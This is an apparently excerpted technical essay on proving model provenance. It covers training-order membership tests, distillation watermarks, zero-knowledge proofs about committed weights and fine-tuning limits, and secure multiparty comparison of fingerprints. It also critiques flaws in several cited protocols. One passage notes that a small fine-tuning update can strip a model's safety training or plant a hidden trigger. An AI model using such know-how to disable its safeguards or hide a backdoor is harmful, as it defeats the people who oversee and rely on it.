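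Extensive further training weakens the trace but doesn't quickly erase it. Comparing Pythia-6.9B after 140,000 training steps with the order of the training data from its first 70,000 steps gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. B can't defeat the test just by hiding its model's probabilities, because A can send the model the first 16 tokens of a passage and check whether the next token it produces matches the original. With one attempt on each of 3 million passages, this gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ for OLMo-7B.

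A closed developer may have more trouble with the reference model. With one version of Pythia-6.9B and 20 million tokens of queries, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻²⁰ when the reference was its near-twin, trained on almost the same data in a different order. The p-value was 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference and 0.21 with no reference. Nobody outside A can supply a near-twin of A's model, so A would have to train one. A smaller one may be enough, since a Pythia model with 1 billion weights gave a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

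### When A sees only B's text

Sometimes A can't query B's model and has only text that B published, such as posts from a social media account. The researchers tried two methods for this case. In the first, A counts how many phrases of up to eight tokens B's text shares with each batch of A's training data, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches in training. In the second, A starts from a version of its model saved near the end of training and repeats the rest of the training several times, reshuffling the data each time. A then checks whether B's text is unusually probable under the original model compared with the retrained copies. The second method's p-values are approximate.

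| Method | Source of B's text | Tokens of text | Median p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | Pythia-6.9B, unchanged | 1.28 million | 0.025 |
| Phrase counts | Pythia-6.9B, unchanged | 19.2 million | 0.0003 |
| Phrase counts | Pythia-6.9B, trained 10% longer | 19.2 million | 0.04 |
| Retrained copies | OLMo 2 1B, unchanged | 640 | 0.006 |
| Retrained copies | OLMo 2 7B, unchanged | 640 | 0.001 |

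Counting phrases takes far more text than a typical account produces. The method that uses retrained copies takes only a few paragraphs, but its results vary widely. A quarter of the trials on OLMo 2 7B gave p-values of 0.06 or more, partly because the researchers had only two retrained copies to compare with. In experiments with very small models, this method stopped working once B had been fine-tuned on about 1% as many documents as A was trained on.

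### Does the test detect distillation?

Nobody knows yet. The derivatives in these experiments are fine-tunes, averages of fine-tunes, or models that somebody trained further. None is a distilled student.

The test could in principle work on such a student. The results on text alone show that the answers from A's model carry some trace of its training order, and a student trained on enough of them might pick up part of that trace. But the trace was faint even in text that came straight from the original model, so a high p-value would be almost no evidence that B didn't distill A's model. A low p-value would be evidence of a connection, but A couldn't tell from it whether B had copied the weights or trained on the answers.

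### The training order becomes the secret

This test doesn't reveal B's weights, but for a court to check the p-value, A's developer would have to disclose A's training texts and their order. Many developers refuse to do this because of copyright claims or competition. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* therefore proposes running the test on only the part of the record that the developer is willing to disclose, such as the relative order of the Wikipedia articles in the training data. The p-value stays valid because part of a randomly shuffled list is also in random order. Anyone could then repeat the queries and recompute the correlation. English Wikipedia has far more than a million passages of 64 tokens, so the test might not lose much statistical power.

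Using public text also solves the smaller problem that every query reveals some of A's training data to B, which adds up to as much as 64 million tokens.

But the proposal doesn't protect B from a dishonest A. If nobody else has seen the order, A can query B's model first, sort the articles by the probabilities it gives them, and claim that was its training order. The p-value would then be tiny for any model. Committing to the order in advance doesn't fully prevent this, because A could sort the articles from hard to easy, an order that any competent model's probabilities would partly match. It would be safer for A to commit to its list of texts before training, then shuffle the list using a random number that a public source draws after the commitment. The order is then random whatever A does, so an honest B doesn't need to trust A. A can't do this for models it has already trained.

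A could also prove the correlation without revealing its training order. It has both that order and the answers from B's model, which is all a zero-knowledge proof would need. The verifier would still have to make some queries of its own to confirm that A reported the answers correctly.

### Marks that survive distillation

Some tests do target distillation. In most of them A has to mark its outputs or its model in advance.

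A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated text. To create it, A's system picks each token using numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding text, instead of ordinary random numbers. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a student trained on enough of this text picks up a trace of it. According to *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026.

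To look for this trace, Chang and colleagues use a small, unrelated model as a probe. They calculate the direction the probe's weights would move if it were trained on the answers from B's model. They do the same for A's outputs under the real key and under 999 decoy keys that A never used, and remove the directions that ordinary models have in common. If B distilled A's model, the real key's direction should be the closest to B's. As in the shuffle test, the real key's rank among the 1,000 gives the p-value.

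Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 student models with up to 8.2 billion weights, all distilled from one teacher on mathematical problems. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of the students with the watermark setting that was easiest to detect and 45% with the hardest. With the hardest setting, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training examples carried the watermark. The test also works only on the subject that B distilled. When they questioned maths-trained students about programming, the test detected 5% or fewer at a false-positive rate of 1%.

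B can also hide the watermark in its model's answers by fine-tuning further on clean reasoning examples. After this, detection at the same 1% rate fell to between 1% and 2%. The watermark was still in the weights, because a different detector, which uses the student's own probabilities on the texts it was distilled from, identified between 82% and 97% of these students. In a dispute, A might have those texts in its logs, and a protocol that keeps B's weights secret could run that detector.

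Sun and colleagues instead mark the model by fine-tuning it to phrase its conclusions on one subject with private sentence structures. They then count how often a suspect model uses those structures. A student model exceeded their detection threshold even when only 5% of its distillation data came from the chosen subject. Their experiments used small models, and A would need to plant the mark before B starts collecting answers.

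*Leave It to the Experts* (2025) needs no mark. It trains one proxy model on the teacher's answers and another on the suspect's. Both proxies are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised parts, and the test compares which parts the two proxies use. The paper reports 100% accuracy, but it tested only one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and one type of student. This is too narrow to show how often the method would wrongly flag a model that was not trained on the teacher's answers.

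### Checking B's training data against A's logs

A more direct way to prove distillation is to find A's answers in B's training data. A has logs of what its model wrote, B has its training set, and neither wants to show them. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, designed a protocol for a similar case, in which a bank suspects a company of training on stolen customer records. With A's logged answers in place of the bank's records, it would work as follows:

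1. Before B trains, A computes a commitment to each logged answer, arranges the commitments in a tree, and publishes the short value at its root.
2. B publishes commitments to its training data, also before training.
3. After training, B proves in zero knowledge that each training step followed correctly from the committed data.
4. For each of B's training examples, A proves to an auditor whether the example's commitment is in A's tree.

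The auditor learns that B's final weights came from the committed data and which of the examples belong to A, without seeing their contents.

Sharma ran this on linear and logistic regression models with up to a couple of dozen weights, whereas a large language model has billions. The tests used between 8 and 256 records of up to 23 numbers each. At the largest setting, each training step needed a proof of about 80 kilobytes, which took about 3 seconds to produce and half a second to check.

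The protocol also has a gap that an accused B could exploit. B commits to its data twice, in different forms for the training proof and the overlap check, and nothing yet forces the two commitments to contain the same data. B could therefore train on A's answers and submit a clean dataset for the overlap check. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

Even without the gap, the check finds only identical records. If B changes one word of an answer, it gets an unrelated commitment and the auditor finds no match. B could defeat the check by asking another model to paraphrase everything it collected from A, and the answers would remain mostly as useful for training. The commitment also contains no random number, because both sides have to compute the same commitment from the same record. Anyone who can guess one of B's training examples can therefore compute its commitment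 and look for it in B's published list.

Private set intersection takes less computation. It is a joint computation that lets two parties learn which items their lists share and nothing else. Sharma cites systems that compare lists of a million items in under six seconds. The method is also weak against paraphrasing, and because it doesn't prove what B was trained on, B can leave A's answers off its list.

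### Where queries can replace weights

If B fine-tuned A's model and sells access to the result, the palimpsestic test can replace a comparison of weights, provided A recorded the order of its training data and has a good reference model. It also solves two problems that comparing weights does not. If A and B both built on the same open-weight model, B's model is still independent of the order in which A shuffled its own data, so the shared ancestor does not cause a false positive. Because that order is specific to A's training run, a low p-value also shows that B's model depends on A's and not the reverse.

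The test can't show that B's model is independent of A's, however. A high p-value may mean that the models are independent, but it may also mean that A sent too few queries, chose a poor reference, or tested a copy that B had since trained for a long time. A also can't test a model that B uses only internally. A regulator who approved a particular file of weights learns nothing about that file from B's public service unless B also proves that the answers came from it, which takes a lot of computation for a large model.

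## What can a zero-knowledge proof about committed weights establish?

Once B has committed to a file of weights, it can prove statements about that file without revealing it. But whoever produces the proof has to know every secret that the statement depends on. To prove that its model and A's have a similarity score of 97, B would need A's weights and the random number that A used in its commitment.

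Proofs about both models therefore suit disputes in which A's model is open or B holds A's weights under a licence. When each company knows only its own weights, neither can produce such a proof, but each can prove something about its own model and publish the result for others to compare.

### A fingerprint with a proof attached

*HuRef* takes this approach. Each owner privately computes the three invariants of its model. Publishing the invariants could reveal statistics of the weights, so the owner uses a small neural network, shared by all owners, to compress their roughly 100 million numbers into 512. An image generator trained on photographs of dogs then turns the 512 numbers into a picture of a dog, and similar invariants produce similar pictures.

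The researchers showed 72 people the pictures for 51 derived models and asked them to pick the closest match among the pictures for 18 base models. The participants chose correctly 94.74% of the time.

A picture alone proves nothing, since B could publish any dog it likes. B therefore commits to its weights and attaches a zero-knowledge proof of three facts:

1. B knows a set of weights, a table *X* of token embeddings and a random number that together match the published commitment.
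2. The invariants follow from *X* and the matrices in the last two blocks of the committed model.
3. The picture follows from the invariants.

None of these three facts requires *X* to come from the committed model's own embedding table. B could commit to its real weights together with a table of random numbers, then take *X* from that table and compute the invariants correctly. All three facts would be true, but the resulting dog image would look nothing like A's. A fourth condition, that *X* consists of specified rows of the model's own embedding table, would prevent this.

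*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes publishing a string of bits derived from a model's refusal vector, a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests. The owner compares this vector with a series of random directions and records one bit for each, depending on whether the vector points toward or away from it. If two models' vectors are θ degrees apart, each bit matches with probability 1 − θ/180. Vectors at right angles match on about half the bits, and vectors with a cosine of 0.99 match on about 95%.

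The owner then proves in zero knowledge that the bits came from its weights. The proof lets others trust the bits, but it doesn't establish how often unrelated models have similar refusal vectors.

### A proven score against an open model

If A's model is open, B can skip the picture and use the second proof in *HuRef*, which covers the score itself (the cosine between B's invariants and A's).

Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which is much easier to check than to do. To check that *M* = *UV*, a verifier can draw a random vector *r* and compare *U*(*Vr*) with *Mr*. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, and if even one entry of *M* is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. Zero-knowledge systems use similar random checks on hidden numbers.

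However, *HuRef* reports no implementation of either proof, and no proving time or proof size. Its appendix on commitments explains why B can't swap models after committing. Its appendix on computing resources lists two hours on one graphics card to train the compressing network, a little processor time to compute the invariants, and eight days on four larger cards to reproduce competing methods. It lists nothing for the proofs, so they are best treated as a proposed design.

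### Proving that B's model is a limited update

If B holds A's weights legitimately, it can prove much more than a score, using the protocols that Shang and colleagues designed for permitted updates in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*. A verifier, such as a regulator, chooses a rule for the change Δ = *W*₁ − *W*₀ between the committed base weights and B's committed new ones, matrix by matrix, and B proves that it kept to the rule. The paper offers three:

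- The norm of Δ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most ε.
- The rank of Δ is at most *r*, meaning that Δ is a sum of *r* matrices that each come from multiplying one column by one row.
- At most *k* entries of Δ differ from zero.

The rank rule fits LoRA, a popular and resource-efficient fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank matrix to the original weights.

A sound proof that the matrices satisfy any of these rules is also strong evidence of descent, if the rule's limits are tight enough. If ε is a twentieth of the norm of *W*₀, the cosine between the two matrices stays above 0.998. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, but B chooses only about 65,000 numbers to specify a rank-8 change. The rest of *W*₁ comes from *W*₀, even if the change is large.

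### How the rank proof works

B first turns each matrix into a polynomial in two variables, using the entry in row *i* and column *j* as the coefficient of *X*ⁱ*Y*ʲ, with the rows and columns numbered from 0. The matrix that comes from multiplying column *a* by row *b* then becomes a product *f*(*X*)*g*(*Y*), where the coefficients of *f* are the entries of *a* and those of *g* are the entries of *b*. So Δ has rank at most *r* exactly when its polynomial is a sum of *r* such products:

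*P*_Δ(*X*, *Y*) = *f*₁(*X*)*g*₁(*Y*) + … + *f*ᵣ(*X*)*g*ᵣ(*Y*).

Suppose Δ has the rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). Its polynomial is 3 + *Y* + 6*X* + 2*XY*, which equals (1 + 2*X*)(3 + *Y*), so Δ has rank 1. At *X* = 4 and *Y* = 5, both forms give 72.

In the protocol, B first commits to the polynomials of *W*₀ and *W*₁ and to all the *f*s and *g*s. The verifier then picks a random point (*x*, *y*), and B has to show that the equation holds there. Suppose B had secretly changed the last entry of Δ from 2 to 7, which raises the rank to 2, but still committed to 1 + 2*X* and 3 + *Y*. At (4, 5), the left side would be 172 and the right side 72. The two sides differ by 5*xy*, which is zero only if *x* or *y* is zero. If the verifier chooses each coordinate from *q* possible values, B avoids detection with probability about 2/*q*.

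Two different polynomials of degree at most *D* agree at a random point with probability at most *D*/*q*. For matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096 and a *q* of about 2²⁵⁶, this probability is less than 2⁻²⁴³.

The algebra is sound, but an exact equation does not allow for rounding. If B adds a LoRA update to the original weights and rounds each result to the precision at which it stores the model, the rounding errors add a matrix that usually has full rank, so an honest B would fail the test. B could commit to the unrounded sums instead, but those would differ slightly from the weights it uses.

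As written, the protocol also isn't fully zero-knowledge, because B opens the values of the committed polynomials at (*x*, *y*). Each value combines millions of weights into one number, so it reveals little by itself, but someone who guessed B's exact weights could use it to confirm the guess. B could avoid this by keeping the values in commitments and proving only that they satisfy the equation.

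### How the sparse proof works

To prove that it changed at most *k* weights, B commits to a list of zeros and ones that marks the changed positions, and to a list Δ′ of the changes. It proves that the first list contains at most *k* ones and that Δ′ is zero wherever the first list is zero. The verifier then draws a random number for each weight, forming a list *r*, and B proves that

*r* · *W*₁ − *r* · *W*₀ = *r* · Δ′.

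If B changed any weight that is missing from Δ′, this equation holds with probability only 1/*q*. The verifier never learns which weights changed or by how much.

The same kind of check would work for merging, which Shang and colleagues don't cover. If B averaged A's model with a third model *W*₂, B could commit to all three models and prove that *r* · *W*₁ = ½(*r* · *W*₀ + *r* · *W*₂). Rounding would cause the same problem as in the rank proof.

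### An error in the norm proof

For the norm rule, B relies on random projections. Each projection gives every entry of Δ a random plus or minus sign and adds them up:

*z* = ±Δ₁ ± Δ₂ ± … ± Δₙ.

The average of *z*² over all choices of signs is the squared norm of Δ, so a small update usually gives a small *z*. B commits to *m* such projections and proves that each one follows from the committed models and lies between −τ and τ, where

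τ = ε√(2 ln(2*m*/δ))

and δ is the chance of error that the verifier will tolerate. With the paper's values of *m* = 40 and δ = 0.005, τ is about 4.4ε.

This limit is far too loose. If B changes a single weight by 4ε, every projection is either 4ε or −4ε, so all 40 pass and the verifier always accepts an update four times the permitted size. But according to the paper's theorem, an update larger than about 1.35ε passes with a probability of at most 0.005.

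The error is in the proof of the theorem. Shang and colleagues start from a standard inequality for a projection of an update with norm |Δ|:

Pr(|*z*| > *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−*t*²/(2|Δ|²)).

This inequality limits how often *z* is large, which helps show that an honest B rarely fails. Showing that a cheat rarely passes requires a limit on how often *z* is small. The sketch in the main text and the full proof in the appendix both use the first limit as if it were the second.

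The paper also reports 500 trials of each proof against an update that broke the rule, using 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. The last column shows how many rejections the protocols, as described, should produce.

| Rule | What the cheat did | Reported rejections | Expected rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank at most 8 | Rank 16 | 500 | 500 |
| At most 100 changed weights | Changed 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Norm at most ε | Norm of 1.5ε, with the excess spread evenly | 498 | About 63 |

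The last figure follows from the normal distribution. When an update of norm 1.5ε is spread over millions of weights, *z* is close to normal with a standard deviation of 1.5ε. A single projection exceeds 4.4ε with probability about 0.0034, and at least one of 40 projections exceeds it about 13% of the time.

A lower threshold of about 2.3ε would explain the 498 rejections. But it would also reject about one in six honest updates of norm 0.8ε, the size used in the paper's speed tests, whereas the paper reports no false rejections in 500 honest trials. It is hard to see how the protocol as described could have produced these results.

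B could probably repair the norm proof by proving a limit on the average of the *z*² values, which estimates the squared norm, instead of on each *z*. With 200 projections and a limit of 1.5ε², an update of norm ε spread over many weights would fail less than once in 100,000 tries, and one of norm 1.5ε would pass about once in 12,000.

Even that is safe only if the verifier draws the signs. In the prototype, B derives them from a hash of its own messages, so it can privately recommit with a new random number until it passes. The chance of passing on each try would then have to be negligible, which would take a few thousand projections.

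### The run on GPT-2

Shang and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, after fine-tuning it with rank-8 LoRA. They used the rank proof for 48 attention matrices, the norm proof with ε = 3 for 24 feed-forward matrices, and the sparse proof for the token embeddings. The proofs totaled 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the raw difference between the models. All 48 attention matrices passed the rank-8 rule and failed a stricter rank-4 rule.

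LoRA normally freezes the original weights, so layers without a LoRA update shouldn't change at all. But the paper reports changes in these layers with norms between 0.3 and 2.9, just within the limit of 3, and doesn't explain them.

The prototype also simulates its polynomial commitments, so its results show roughly how large the proofs would be but not that the system is secure. The reported verification times look doubtful. For the largest matrix in the speed tests, the verifier is supposed to regenerate 40 lists of random signs, about 2.7 billion signs in all, yet the reported time is 0.39 milliseconds.

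Another limit for a regulator is that the rules cover only the size and shape of the change. A small update can still remove a model's safety training or plant a hidden trigger, so the researchers recommend testing the model's behaviour separately.

### Are such rules necessary?

Shang and colleagues claim that short proofs are impossible without rules like these. They argue that if a rule lets B change a fixed fraction of the weights in any way, the proof has to be about as long as the model.

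Their argument doesn't establish that the proof must be long, though that may still be true. In the argument, Alice has *W*₀ and Bob has *W*₁. Alice runs the prover and sends the proof to Bob, who checks it to learn whether their two lists are close. An established theorem shows that Alice can't tell him this in a short message, so they conclude that the proof can't be short either. But the prover needs both *W*₀ and *W*₁, and Alice can't run it because she has only *W*₀. A can't write a proof about B's secret model for the same reason.

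In practice it matters little, because the claim concerns proofs that hold even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. Systems that are secure only against provers with realistic computing power can produce short proofs for almost any rule. The paper's comparison system proves the norm rule in 192 bytes, but it takes about 11 hours for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

### Why a large distance doesn't prove independence

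Suppose A's model is open and B is accused of deriving its own model from it. B proves that the cosine similarity between the two models' weights is 0.001. Even if the proof is valid, it doesn't show that B's model is independent of A's, because a disguised copy can have an equally low cosine similarity.

To prove descent, B can use the transformation from A's weights to its own, such as a rank-8 update, as the secret witness. To prove independence, B has to show that no such transformation exists. The hidden units in a block of 14,336 can be arranged in 14,336 × 14,335 × … × 1 orders, so B can't compare A's model with its own in every order.

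Invariants avoid this problem because one calculation covers every rearrangement that leaves them unchanged. A proof that B's invariants have a cosine similarity near zero with A's rules out a copy disguised by any of these rearrangements.

An honest B should be able to get such a score even if it followed A's recipe exactly. *HuRef* trained four models of 350 million weights with the same data, batches and settings, changing only the random seed. The cosine between the invariants of any two of these models was between 0.021 and 0.024.

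But the proof can expose a disguised copy only if the invariants cancel the rearrangements used to disguise it. A thief could use Zhu and colleagues' disguise, which the three invariants miss, and then give a valid proof of a low score. The invariants in the statement being proved should therefore at least include the normalisation weights.

B could also prove the result of Zhu and colleagues' robust test, which detected these disguised copies. The test needs the one-to-one pairing of two sets of hidden units that has the highest total similarity. B can find this pairing outside the proof and then prove only that no other pairing is better. To do so, B can assign a number to every unit in both models, such that the similarity of any two units, one from each model, is at most the sum of their numbers, and equals that sum for the units it paired. No other pairing can then have a higher total.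 The proof would still have to cover every possible pair of units in every block.

All of these proofs compare B's model with A's, so B must know A's weights to produce them. They also clear B only of copying A's model.

### Proving the training run

B can prove how it trained its model without needing A's weights to write the proof. It commits to its training data, the random seed that generated its starting weights, and its final weights. It then proves that running the declared training algorithm on that data, from those starting weights, produces the committed final weights. This would be the strongest evidence of independence because it covers the model's complete training history instead of comparing the two models, and it would work when both models are secret.

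Such a proof is convincing because the seed is short. A model with 7 billion weights contains far more information than a 256-bit seed, so B can't encode A's weights in the seed. B could try many seeds and keep the one whose starting weights most resemble A's, but the resemblance would still be tiny. Among *N* random directions in *n* dimensions, the best cosine with a fixed direction is only about √(2 ln *N*/*n*). For 7 billion weights and 2⁸⁰ seeds, far more than B could try, the best cosine is about 0.0001.

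B's choice of seed does matter for whether training is fair. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues trained a simple classifier with 1,000 different seeds and compared the results with a reference model. A dishonest trainer could flip up to 13.4% of the classifier's confident predictions by choosing among these seeds, while still following the training algorithm exactly. A proof of training can therefore show that B started from scratch without ruling out this kind of manipulation.

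The declared algorithm also has to be an ordinary one. Otherwise, B could add a term that pulls the weights towards a hidden list of numbers, which could be A's weights. Because the data stays secret, the proof also doesn't exclude distillation, in which B trains its model on A's answers.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because B has to prove every training step. Kaizen, a system for proving the training of neural networks, needs about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Researchers have therefore looked for statements that take less computation to prove, but these leave out the training history that makes a proof of training useful here.

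### Proofs that skip the history

Tan and colleagues prove that a model is close to the best possible one for its training data, however its owner found it. Their method needs a strongly convex loss function, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point *w*\*. The steepness of the bowl at any point *w*, written |∇*L*(*w*)|, is at least *m* times the distance to the bottom, where *m* measures how sharply the bowl curves. This gives

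|*w* − *w*\*| ≤ |∇*L*(*w*)|/*m*.

Adding a common penalty on large weights to the loss guarantees that *m* is at least a known number λ. The owner therefore only has to prove that the slope at its final weights is small. The size of this proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The choice of seed hardly matters, because every honest run ends near the same point.

For the same reason, the proof is not evidence of independence. If the data and the loss determine the weights almost completely, two developers who use the same data will get nearly identical models without any contact. A stolen copy of one of these models would have the same weights too, so the proof can't distinguish copying from independent training. The experiments cover logistic regression and support vector machines, two simple kinds of classifier. Tan and colleagues cite work that recasts some neural networks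 as convex problems, but in ordinary training of a large language model the loss has no single lowest point, which is why the four models trained from different seeds in *HuRef* ended up with such different weights.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe a "proof of training" for language models that also leaves out the training. It works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable results.
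2. B commits to its weights.
3. The auditor chooses test passages, which B couldn't have prepared for.
4. B runs the committed model on the passages, publishes the result, and proves layer by layer that it is correct.

This shows how well the committed model predicts those passages, but a stolen model may predict them just as well as an independent one. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of provenance. They estimated their performance figures by adding up timings of individual operations on synthetic numbers, rather than by timing a complete proof about a real model.

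The method could still strengthen other evidence by ruling out a file of random numbers, which would otherwise pass as an independent model. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary has an average loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4, on any text. Competent models have a far lower loss, so proving a low loss would rule out such a file. It wouldn't rule out an unrelated model that works well, so the auditor would still need evidence that B had committed to the right model.

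A zero-knowledge proof could also extend the palimpsestic test, which looks for traces of A's training order, to a model that B doesn't offer to the public. A would supply passages from its training data, and B would prove the probability its committed model assigns to each. B needs only its own weights for this, so the test avoids the one-prover limit even when both models are secret.

At the speeds Liang and colleagues estimate for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, one graphics card would take two to three months to prove the results for 64 million tokens, though B could split the work among many cards.

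## Can the two owners compute the comparison jointly?

Secure multiparty computation lets A and B compare their models without a prover who has both sets of weights. Each owner works with their own weights and sends the other only numbers that look random. They combine their results at the end to get the answer.

The main operation is the inner product, the sum of products in the numerator of the cosine formula. Two parties can compute it without revealing their vectors to each other, as an example with two numbers per vector illustrates.

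### One inner product

A has *x* = (3, 4) and B has *y* = (4, 3). They do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 125 becomes 24. A third participant, the dealer, hands out random numbers beforehand and never sees *x* or *y*.

1. The dealer picks two random vectors, *a* = (10, 20) and *b* = (30, 40). Their inner product is 1,100, or 90 modulo 101, which the dealer splits at random into 50 and 40. A gets *a* and 50, and B gets *b* and 40.
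2. A sends *x* + *a* = (13, 24) to B, and B sends *y* + *b* = (34, 43) to A.
3. A computes 50 − *a* · (*y* + *b*) = 50 − 1,200 = −1,150, which is 62 modulo 101.
4. B computes (*x* + *a*) · *y* + 40 = 124 + 40 = 164, which is 63 modulo 101.
5. They exchange these two numbers, called shares, and add them. The sum is 125, or 24 modulo 101.

The inner product of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is indeed 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The method works for any vectors because the two shares add up to *a* · *b* − *a* · (*y* + *b*) + (*x* + *a*) · *y*, and every term except *x* · *y* cancels.

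| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Own vector | (3, 4) | (4, 3) |
| From the dealer | (10, 20) and 50 | (30, 40) and 40 |
| From the other side, before the shares | (34, 43) | (13, 24) |
| Own share | 62 | 63 |

A can't work out *y* from (34, 43). If *y* were (0, 0), *b* would have to be (34, 43), and if *y* were (90, 7), *b* would have to be (45, 36). The dealer was equally likely to pick either *b*, so A can't rule out any *y*. The number 50 doesn't help, because the dealer split 90 at random. B is in the same position with (13, 24). A learns nothing from B's share, 63, beyond the result, 24, since A could get 63 by subtracting its own share, 62, from 24.

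A does learn something from the result itself. A knows that 3*y*₁ + 4*y*₂ = 24 and that *y* has length 5, and (4, 3) is the only pair of whole numbers that fits. With millions of numbers in each vector, a single score reveals far less about any one of them.

A must also use each random vector only once. If it added the same *a* to a second vector, B could subtract one message from the other and get the difference between A's two vectors.

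### Doing without the dealer

The dealer never sees the weights but could still expose them. If it secretly told A that *b* was (30, 40), A could subtract this from (34, 43) and get *y*. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) relies on such a dealer and suggests replacing it with either trusted hardware or a preparatory protocol in which the two parties generate the random numbers themselves.

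A and B could also use the Paillier encryption scheme, which lets anyone add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, without decrypting anything. A encrypts 3 and 4 so that only A can decrypt them, and sends them to B. B multiplies them by 4 and 3, adds the results, and subtracts a random number of its own, say 63. A decrypts the result and gets 24 − 63, which is 62 modulo 101. A and B now have the same shares as before, without needing a dealer.

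This takes more computation and traffic than the dealer's version. With a 1,024-bit Paillier key, which is short by current standards, each encrypted number takes 256 bytes, while a masked number in the dealer's version takes 8.

### The protocol for A and B

A full comparison adds a few steps around the inner product:

1. **Agree on the rules.** A and B fix the score, the threshold *T*, the rounding, and who receives the answer. The three invariants are a convenient score here because comparing them takes one inner product, although the robust test is harder to fool.
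2. **Commit.** Each publishes a commitment to its weights before the dealer hands out any random numbers.
3. **Compute locally.** Each computes its own model's invariants on its own machines and scales the resulting vector to length one, so that the inner product equals the cosine.
4. **Combine.** They exchange masked vectors and compute their shares of the score.
5. **Compare with *T*.** They keep the shares secret and use them to compute only whether the score is at least *T*.
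6. **Reveal.** They combine their shares of that one answer, yes or no.

Weights are fractions, but the protocol works with whole numbers. Song and colleagues multiply each fraction by 2²⁶, round down, and calculate modulo 2⁶⁴. The same method would work for the invariants. The inner product of two vectors of length one is at most 1, or 2⁵² once both vectors are multiplied by 2²⁶, so the result can't wrap around the way 125 did in the example. Each side would send about 100 million 8-byte numbers, or 0.8 gigabytes, whatever the size of its model.

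The comparison with *T* needs another step because neither side may see the score. Suppose the threshold in the example is a cosine of 0.8, so the answer is yes if the inner product is between 20 and 25. The dealer picks a random mask, 70, and splits it into 15 for A and 55 for B. A announces 62 + 15 = 77. B announces 63 + 55 = 118, or 17 modulo 101. Both can now add 77 and 17 to get the masked score, 94, but neither knows the mask.

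The dealer has also prepared an answer for each of the 101 possible masked scores. For each one, it subtracted 70, wrote down 1 if the result was between 20 and 25, and 0 otherwise, then split that digit into two random shares. A has the list of first shares and B has the list of second ones. At position 94, A finds 17 and B finds 85. These add up to 102, which is 1 modulo 101, so the answer is yes.

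With 64-bit numbers, such a list would have 2⁶⁴ entries. Song and colleagues use function secret sharing, which replaces each list with a short key from which its owner can compute any entry. The key for one comparison is roughly a kilobyte.

A and B do as much as possible locally because joint computation is slow. According to *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), even the most efficient protocol of the time for running a language model on hidden data had a 73-fold overhead. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Lightweight Trusted Hardware* (Huang, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) measured how long different operations took in AlexNet, an image classifier. Matrix products and similar operations took 85% of the running time in an ordinary run but only 5% in a joint computation. Simple steps such as comparisons took most of the other 95%, and the protocol for A and B needs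 only one such step.

### Stopping a party that cheats

The protocol so far keeps A's and B's data secret from each other if both follow it, but it doesn't protect either from cheating by the other. B can cheat by entering (0, 0) instead of its real vector. It then sends A (30, 40), which looks as random as (34, 43), and the score is 0. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because nothing yet checks that the vector B enters comes from the weights it committed to.

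B therefore has to add a zero-knowledge proof that the message it sent is the sum of the dealer's *b* and the invariants of B's committed weights. The dealer also has to commit to *b*, because otherwise B could send (30, 40) and claim that *b* was (26, 37), which would make its vector look like the honest (4, 3). A has to give the same proof about its own message. Each owner needs only its own weights for this, so the one-prover limit doesn't apply.

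B can also cheat later by changing its share. If it subtracts 20 from 63 and continues with 43, the score falls from 24 to 4 and the answer changes from yes to no. B can do this without knowing anything about A's weights, and A can't detect the change.

Authenticated shares prevent this by attaching a secret tag to every value. The dealer picks a random key, say 7, and gives 3 to A and 4 to B, so neither knows the whole key. The tag of a value is the value times the key. For the masked score of 94, the tag is 658, or 52 modulo 101, and A and B hold shares of it, say 25 and 27. To check an announced value, each side multiplies it by its part of the key and subtracts its share of the tag. The two results must add up to 0:

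| Announced masked score | A's result | B's result | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 (honest) | 3 × 94 − 25 = 257 | 4 × 94 − 27 = 349 | 0 |
| 74 (B subtracted 20) | 3 × 74 − 25 = 197 | 4 × 74 − 27 = 269 | 62 |

To pass the check after cheating, B would have to add 39, which is 20 times the key modulo 101, to its result. B doesn't know the key, so it has to guess, and has a 1 in 101 chance of being right. With a 64-bit key the chance is negligible. Both sides commit to their results before revealing them, so B can't wait for A's and then choose its own to match. In a real protocol, the dealer supplies tags for its random numbers too, and the parties carry the tags through every addition and multiplication.

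Song and colleagues measured how much time and traffic this protection adds by running one calculation in MP-SPDZ, a general-purpose toolkit for joint computation. The version that is safe against curious parties took 183 seconds and 1.26 terabytes of traffic. The version with authenticated shares took 586 seconds and 10.88 terabytes. Their own specialised program, which is safe only against curious parties, took 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes, plus 5.7 gigabytes of random material prepared beforehand. The choice of protocol affected time and traffic more than the protection against cheating did, so a specialised program for the inner product could be much faster than MP-SPDZ even with authenticated shares.

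### Who learns the answer first

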